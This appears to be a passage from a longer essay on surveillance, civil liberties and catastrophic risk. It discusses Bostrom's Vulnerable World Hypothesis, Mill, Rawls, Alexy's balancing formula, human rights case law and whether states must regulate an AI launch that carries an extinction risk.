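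How much freedom people would have to give up depends on how hard the technology is to make. If it requires rare materials or enormous factories, inspectors can watch a few sites and leave everyone else alone. If anybody could make it at home, inspectors would have to watch every home.

### A bomb that anyone could make

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would have happened if sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass could set off a nuclear explosion. Sooner or later every physics student would have known how to destroy a city, and some people would have done it. Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that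 invents it.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is the present one, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes, and no world authority can reliably stop states. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom counts the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or something about as bad, as devastation. He does not argue that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

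Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, and nobody knows how to remove every would-be mass murderer from the population. Bostrom therefore thinks that general protection would require extremely effective policing and, for some dangers, strong global governance. In one version he imagines, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts officers when it detects anything suspicious. If this cost about $140 per person each year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of global economic output.

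Ordinary policing would fail against such a bomb. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be 8,000 such people worldwide, and police who caught 99% of them would still lose 80 cities. Software that wrongly accused one harmless person in 10,000 would accuse 800,000, or 100 for every real plotter. Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support imprisoning innocent people at about that rate. On the threshold view, the public might be right, because if each plotter would have killed 100,000 people, the police would save 1,000 lives for every innocent person they locked up.

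That calculation assumes that the bomb exists. Until someone invents it, the case for universal surveillance is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable, as Bostrom himself says. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he had yet to see data showing that small groups can do more and more damage, and he worried that "bad cases make bad law". The lack of such data is a good reason not to assume that the world is already becoming more vulnerable, but we can infer little from it about a sudden discovery like Bostrom's bomb, which no trend would have predicted.

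### Mill and the sale of poison

Under Mill's harm principle, society may use power over someone against his will only "to prevent harm to others". His own good is not a sufficient reason. This rules out the developer's second system, since he cannot justify forcing people to live under it by saying it will be good for them. The principle allows society to stop people who want to blow up cities, but freedom tags would mostly restrict people who would never hurt anyone.

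Mill thought governments could abuse the power to prevent crimes much more easily than the power to punish them, because nearly anything a person does could make some crime easier. If people used poison only for murder, he argued, the state would be right to ban its sale, but they also use it for innocent purposes. So he proposed that sellers record the buyer's name, the quantity and the purpose. Honest customers could still buy poison, and a poisoner would be easier to catch.

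Some of Bostrom's more modest suggestions resemble Mill's register. For example, governments could require people to order DNA from a few closely monitored companies instead of buying machines that make it, and could require suppliers to check who their customers are. These measures affect only people who want something dangerous. They would not work for a bomb made of glass and metal, because everybody has those materials. Anyone who proposes to watch the whole population should therefore first show that such measures would not work against the particular danger.

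Surveillance can also make people less free even if no one is punished. Mill wanted people to try out different ways of living, and he feared pressure to conform almost as much as bad laws. Bostrom concedes that people might become more conventional and avoid saying anything provocative if they believed everything they did was being recorded.

### May scientists study what they like?

Freedom of research is partly freedom of thought and partly freedom to act. A biologist who argues that her government exaggerates the danger of pandemics is expressing an opinion. If she grows a deadly virus in a badly sealed laboratory, she is endangering her neighbours, and freedom of thought does not excuse that. Publishing dangerous instructions falls between the two. Mill held that a newspaper may say that corn dealers starve the poor, but that someone who says it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's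 house may deserve punishment. Publishing the recipe for Bostrom's bomb would be more like speaking to the mob, since some readers would surely use it.

In Rawls's terms, laboratory safety rules regulate research, while a ban on a whole subject restricts it. A ban is especially worrying if the government cannot explain it. In Bostrom's story, the United States might have to close every university physics department without saying why, because a full explanation would reveal how to make the bomb. Citizens could not contest such a decision, and a mistaken or dishonest government could also claim that its reasons were too dangerous to reveal.

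In the late 1970s, the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, argued that letting a few experts declare subjects off limits allowed the nuclear establishment to carry on as usual. That is a good reason for outside scrutiny of official secrets, but not for publishing instructions that anybody could follow at home. Judges and independent scientists could examine the government's reasons in private, which would protect the public somewhat, though much less than an open debate would.

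### Emergencies that never end

Bostrom argues that surveillance may have to be ready before the danger appears, since there might be only hours or days of warning. A state could build the cameras and leave most of them switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it is risky even if nobody intends to switch the system on. If there were a 1% chance each year that a government willing to abuse the system came to power, the chance of this happening within 50 years would be 39%. A government that can watch everyone can arrest its opponents before they organise, so the abuse might never end.

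Even governments with good intentions are slow to give up emergency powers. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France declared a state of emergency, extended it repeatedly for two years, and then wrote several of the powers into ordinary law. French voters could still elect a parliament that would repeal those powers, but people wearing freedom tags might not be able to.

A common safeguard is to make emergency powers expire unless parliament renews them. It would help less here, because nobody could uninvent the bomb and parliament would have the same reason to renew the powers every year. Bostrom suggests designing the system to work only when several independent bodies agree and to show officials only what they need to see. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. That may be true, but companies make a very similar argument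 about reckless rivals, and a government that only wanted to spy on people could make it too.

### Freedom for safety

Someone who rejects the developer's second system can consistently accept some surveillance. For a follower of Rawls, the integrity of the person is a basic liberty, so a state that monitors sales of dangerous viruses limits one basic liberty to protect another. Extending people's lives does not protect a basic liberty in this sense, because basic liberties protect us from each other, not from old age.

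Governments could abuse this reasoning, since almost any security measure protects somebody's liberty. Rawls answers that each basic liberty must keep its "central range of application". Freedom tags would fail this test, because it would be very hard to practise an unpopular religion or organise an opposition party while officers could listen in. If people were actually destroying cities with home-made bombs, a follower of Rawls could say that conditions were no longer reasonably favourable. The priority of liberty would then lapse until conditions improved.

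Republicans can accept some surveillance too. A man who can blow up a city whenever he likes dominates everybody who lives there, so surveillance that stops him makes them freer. But if the police answer to nobody, they dominate the citizens in his place. A republican will therefore ask who controls the cameras and whether the public can have them taken down.

Anyone who accepts surveillance that nobody can ever end will find it much harder to refuse the second system. Bostrom notes that his hypothesis requires only that one superpower become strong enough to impose safety on the rest of the world. The second system would do this better than any superpower. It could watch everyone and prevent wars, and unlike a government it would never abuse its position. People who would permanently give up control of their world to be safe have no objection in principle to launching it. To refuse, people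 have to insist on being able to end any such arrangement, even if this makes them somewhat less safe.

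## How does human rights law decide when a right gives way?

When rights conflict with safety, judges start from the wording of treaties. The two most relevant here are the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, and the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. Both make some rights absolute and allow exceptions to others.

| Right | Covenant | European Convention | When a state may infringe it |
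|---|---|---|---|
| Not to be tortured | Article 7 | Article 3 | Never |
| Life | Article 6 | Article 2 | Covenant: if the killing is not "arbitrary". Convention: if force is absolutely necessary for a few listed purposes, such as defending someone from violence |
| Privacy | Article 17 | Article 8 | Covenant: if the interference is neither arbitrary nor unlawful. Convention: if the law allows it and it is necessary for a listed aim, such as public safety |
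| Expression | Article 19 | Article 10 | If the law allows it and it is necessary for a listed aim, such as national security |

Lawyers call privacy and expression qualified rights because a government that interferes with them, for instance by tapping a journalist's phone, can try to show that it had a good enough reason. No reason can justify torture, which is why the judges in Gäfgen's case gave no weight to what the police hoped to achieve by threatening him.

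Both treaties also let a state suspend some of its duties during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. A state may never suspend the ban on torture, and the UN Human Rights Committee says in General Comment 36 that no emergency suspends the right to life either. The committee also says that this right is "not absolute". These statements are compatible because the right protects people against *arbitrary* killing, and a police officer who shoots a gunman to save a hostage does not kill arbitrarily.

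### What makes a killing arbitrary

Thomson would ask whether "arbitrary" means anything more than "wrong". The committee gives the word some content by treating a killing as normally arbitrary if it breaks national or international law. A killing that national law permits is still arbitrary if it is unjust, unpredictable, unnecessary or disproportionate. The committee's conditions for killing in self-defence, including imminence, are much like the philosophers', but it also requires people to direct force only against the attacker. The defender in the tank case might therefore not be allowed to fire, since the child is not attacking anyone.

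Suppose a government, rather than a private developer, launched the system at p = 10%. The committee counts foreseeable and preventable deaths as deprivations of life even if nobody intended them, and says a state may breach the right to life even if the danger never kills anyone. The government would have to show that the launch was necessary, which it could hardly do if it had 40 years to make the system safer. A lawyer could therefore call the launch arbitrary without deciding whether 20 more years is a large enough benefit.

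### Four questions about a restriction

Many courts apply a test called proportionality to qualified rights. Suppose a government wants to read the private messages of everyone who works on AI to discover secret plans for a launch.

A court asks whether the government has a legitimate aim. Article 8 of the Convention lists public safety as one, so a government may aim to prevent a launch that could kill everyone, but not to find out which engineers vote for the opposition. The measure must also be suitable, meaning that it helps achieve the aim. Reading messages would fail this test if people planning a secret launch would meet in person instead.

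Next, the measure must be necessary, meaning that nothing less intrusive would work as well. If inspectors could detect preparations for a launch from the electricity that data centres use, they would not need to read anybody's messages. The court asks whether the benefit is worth the loss of privacy only if the measure passes all these stages.

### Alexy's formula

In *On Balancing and Subsumption*, the German legal philosopher Alexy (2003) argues that at this last stage, the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. He takes his examples from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which thought that compulsory health warnings interfered only lightly with tobacco companies' freedom to do business and that the dangers of smoking were serious, so the warnings were obviously proportionate.

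A harder case concerned the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The constitutional judges considered the order a serious interference with free speech. "Born Murderer" was one of a series of silly jokes about people's names, and they thought it did him moderate harm at most, so it could not justify damages. The magazine did have to pay damages for "cripple", because it seriously humiliated him.

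Alexy puts such reasoning into a formula. With slightly simpler symbols, it is

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

I₁ is how badly the measure interferes with the right, and I₂ is how much the competing interest would suffer without the measure. Each is 1 if light, 2 if moderate and 4 if serious. A₁ and A₂ are the weights that the right and the competing interest have in general, on the same scale. Life, for instance, weighs more than the general freedom to do as one likes. R₁ and R₂ are how reliable the evidence is on each side, with 1 for reliable, ½ for plausible and ¼ for not evidently false. If W is above 1, the right prevails. If it is below 1, the state may go ahead with the measure, and if it is exactly 1, the legislature may choose.

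The court's decision to uphold a ban on cannabis shows how the formula treats uncertainty. The ban certainly restricted people's liberty, so R₁ is 1. Suppose the restriction was moderate. Cannabis might do serious harm to public health, but the judges found parliament's belief that a ban was necessary to prevent this no more than plausible. If the general weights are equal, they cancel out, and

W = (2 × 1) / (4 × ½) = 1

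so parliament was free to impose the ban or not. If the restriction had been serious, W would have been 2 and the ban unconstitutional. Alexy actually works backwards here. Since the court upheld the ban, he infers that the judges cannot have thought the restriction worse than moderate.

A law against the launch would get the same score if the ban were a moderate restriction and the danger of extinction were serious and plausible. The formula has no multiplier k, so the reasons for restricting a qualified right need only weigh as much as the right does. A believer in strong rights might want them to weigh ten or a hundred times as much.

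The formula suits the right to life less well. If it applied to the hijacked plane, the deaths of the passengers and of the people on the ground would both count as serious, so W would be 1 and parliament could choose whom to save. The German judges refused to do that calculation.

### Do the numbers hide the judgement?

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that courts have no rational standards for weighing, so they do it "either arbitrarily or unreflectively". The legal scholar Thomas Riehm argues that the formula's scales are not transparent.

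The law against the launch illustrates Riehm's point. Suppose the evidence of danger is merely not evidently false. Then W is 2 / (4 × ¼) = 2, and the law is unconstitutional. But Alexy also offers a nine-step scale, on which each step doubles the last, from 1 to 256. A restriction in the middle of that scale counts for 16 and the gravest harm for 256, so W becomes

16 / (256 × ¼) = ¼

and the law easily passes. Nobody has changed their mind about the facts or about what matters. Alexy allows for a finer scale of reliability as well, and using one could reverse the result again.

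It is also unclear where a small probability belongs in Alexy's formula. R measures the quality of the evidence, and engineers may have excellent evidence that a disaster is very unlikely. A judge then has to decide, without help from the formula, whether a well-established 1% chance of extinction counts as a serious harm or a light one.

Alexy replies that the numbers are only an illustration. He doesn't believe that legal judgements are precise enough to measure on a continuous scale. Courts rely instead on judgements like "calling a disabled man a cripple humiliates him", and judges give reasons for these that other people can criticise. The formula shows which judgements a court needs and how they fit together, much as a syllogism does.

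This is a good answer to the charge that weighing is arbitrary. However, *Balancing, Subsumption, and the Constraining Role of Legal Text* points out that balancing can be rational without being constrained from outside. Two careful judges could give excellent reasons for different scores, and one would allow the ban while the other struck it down.

### When someone else creates the danger

Human rights treaties bind states, so people whom a private developer endangers cannot accuse him of violating the Covenant. But they can claim that the state has a duty to protect them from him.

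The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Öneryildiz v. Turkey* (2004). In 1991 experts warned that methane could explode at a rubbish tip beside a slum in Istanbul. Methane exploded there in 1993, and the resulting landslide of refuse killed 39 people, including nine of Maşallah Öneryildiz's relatives, according to Quimbee's *Öneryildiz v. Turkey*, a case summary for law students. The Turkish government argued that if the right to life covered such accidents, merely living near an airport or a nuclear power station could count as a violation. It also blamed Öneryildiz for building his house there illegally.

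The judges rejected both arguments. They held that a state must protect people from any activity that may endanger life, "whether public or not". The state must license and supervise dangerous activities, require safety measures and tell the public about the risks. Turkish officials knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk", yet the city council had opposed attempts to make the tip safe or close it. As for the house, the authorities had let the family live there undisturbed and had taxed them.

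The court accepted that a state need not bear an impossible or disproportionate burden. But a system to extract the gas could have prevented the explosion without costing too much. The judges added that warning the residents would not have been enough by itself. By the same reasoning, a government that only made the developer publish his estimate of p would probably fail in its duty.

The city owned the tip, so this case did not test how far the duty extends to private companies. However, the UN Human Rights Committee says that states must take reasonable measures against foreseeable threats to life from private persons and companies, as long as the measures do not burden the state disproportionately.

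### How likely must the harm be?

In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights considered a slower danger. An association of more than 2,000 Swiss women, whose average age was 73, complained that their government was doing too little about climate change, which makes deadly heatwaves more common. The judges said that the right to life applies if there is a "real and imminent" risk, meaning a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat that is fairly close at hand. They thought it questionable whether Switzerland's failings met this condition and decided the case under Article 8 instead.

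The association won, and the judges found violations of Article 8 and of the right of access to a court, according to the Council of Europe's *Three climate change rulings from the European Court of Human Rights*. Climate Rights International's *Countries Must Act to Mitigate the Impact of Climate Change* (2024) reports that one of Switzerland's failures was not quantifying a national limit on emissions. The court gave states little discretion over whether to aim at cutting emissions but a great deal over how, and it did not prescribe any particular measures. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* still listed the follow-up as in progress in April 2026.

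In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on what states owe each other on climate change. The judges were unanimous, according to the American Society of International Law. The opinion is not binding, but the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) calls it authoritative guidance.

The court held that states must try to prevent significant harm to the environment, including harm from private companies. Whether a risk is significant depends on both its probability and its severity, and the higher these are, the more a state must do. A state that disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" fails in its duty even if the science is still uncertain. It must also look for the relevant science, and cannot plead ignorance if it has not. And it must consider whether activities that are harmless separately could be dangerous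 together. The same problem arises when several developers each stay just within a limit on risk.

| Who set the test | What it protects | Risk | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights, 2004 | Life | Real and immediate | Officials knew or ought to have known |
| European Court of Human Rights, 2024 | Life, in climate cases | Real and imminent | The threat is sufficiently ascertainable |
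| UN Human Rights Committee | Life | Any reasonably foreseeable threat | What the state could reasonably foresee |
| International Court of Justice | The environment | Probability and severity combined | Plausible indications are enough |

On the day before a launch at p = 10%, all the tests for the right to life would probably apply. Years earlier, when the system was only a plan, a government could say that the danger was neither immediate nor ascertainable. Oddly, the easiest test to meet protects the environment rather than human life, though that may only reflect which cases people have brought.

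### Must states already regulate dangerous AI?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. Their argument has four main steps:

1. AI might cause extinction, although experts disagree about how likely this is.
2. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for putting off measures against serious or irreversible harm.
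3. This principle is part of general international law, so it applies to AI as well as to the environment.
4. States have a duty to protect the right to life, so they must take precautions against extinction by AI.

For the first step, they cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as nuclear war this century. This is an opinion about what could happen, not how likely it is, but it still seems enough to count as a plausible indication of risk.

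The second step is appealing when waiting for proof could be fatal. During climate negotiations in 1991, Vanuatu's ambassador said, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the precautionary principle is paralysing, because it seems to forbid both regulation and inaction. A ban on AI, for example, might lead to deaths if AI would have cured diseases. But the best-known version of the principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, is milder. Under it, states should not use uncertainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". This avoids paralysis, but somebody still has to decide whether preventing a small chance of extinction is worth the cost.

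The third step is the weakest. Druzin and his co-authors note that states have applied precaution to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. But they acknowledge in footnotes that a World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the precautionary principle as general or customary law, and that at least one scholar thinks it covers only the environment. The International Court of Justice strengthened the principle a few months after their article appeared, but only as part of the duty to prevent environmental harm.

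The fourth step may not depend on the third. If states must protect people from foreseeable threats to life, and extinction by AI is a foreseeable threat, then states must act whether or not precaution is a general principle of law. A government could reply that a danger about which experts disagree is not reasonably foreseeable, but that would be hard to believe if the developer himself put the probability of extinction at 10%.

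People in other countries would find it harder to enforce such a duty. The UN Human Rights Committee says that states must control companies whose activities directly and foreseeably affect lives abroad. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) notes that the committee arguably takes a broader view than usual of whom a state must protect. European judges have been more cautious. On the day they ruled for the Swiss women, they rejected a climate complaint by six young Portuguese people against 32 other countries, because the six were outside those countries' jurisdiction. The United States and China are not parties to the European Convention, and China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it. A woman in Kenya endangered by a laboratory in California or Beijing may therefore have a good legal argument but no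 court that can hear it.

Even if all four steps succeed, it follows only that states must regulate AI, not that they must ban it. Courts leave governments much freedom over methods, so a state might meet this duty by testing and licensing systems like the developer's.

### A crime of endangering humanity

A developer who recklessly endangers everyone may also not be committing an international crime. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a particular national, ethnic, racial or religious group, and a crime against humanity requires an attack directed against civilians. In 2017 the political philosopher Catriona McKinnon proposed a new international crime, "postericide", defined as intentional or reckless conduct capable of causing the near-extinction of humanity.

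The crime is creating the danger, so prosecutors could act before anybody died, as they would have to with the launch. McKinnon was particularly concerned with climate change, but the launch fits her definition better because no single company's emissions could wipe out humanity.

The word "reckless" causes difficulty because it normally means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and the developer would say that 20 more years for everyone justifies a 10% risk. A court would have to decide whether he was right, but people are entitled to know in advance what the criminal law forbids. Making it a crime to launch without a licence would be easier, but the licensing authority would then need to know how much risk to allow. The United States and China do not belong to the International Criminal Court, so they would probably have to pass such a law themselves.

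The judges in the cases above did not say what probability of extinction is acceptable. They did not need to, because the Turkish officials had a clear warning and a cheap remedy, and the Swiss government had not even quantified its limit on emissions. In environmental cases, the European Court of Human Rights looks closely at how a government reached its decision, including whether it carried out proper studies, published the results and let the people affected take part. A government that allowed the launch without investigating p would almost certainly fail this review. If it investigated thoroughly, held public hearings and then accepted a risk of 1%, judges would have much less basis for ruling against it.
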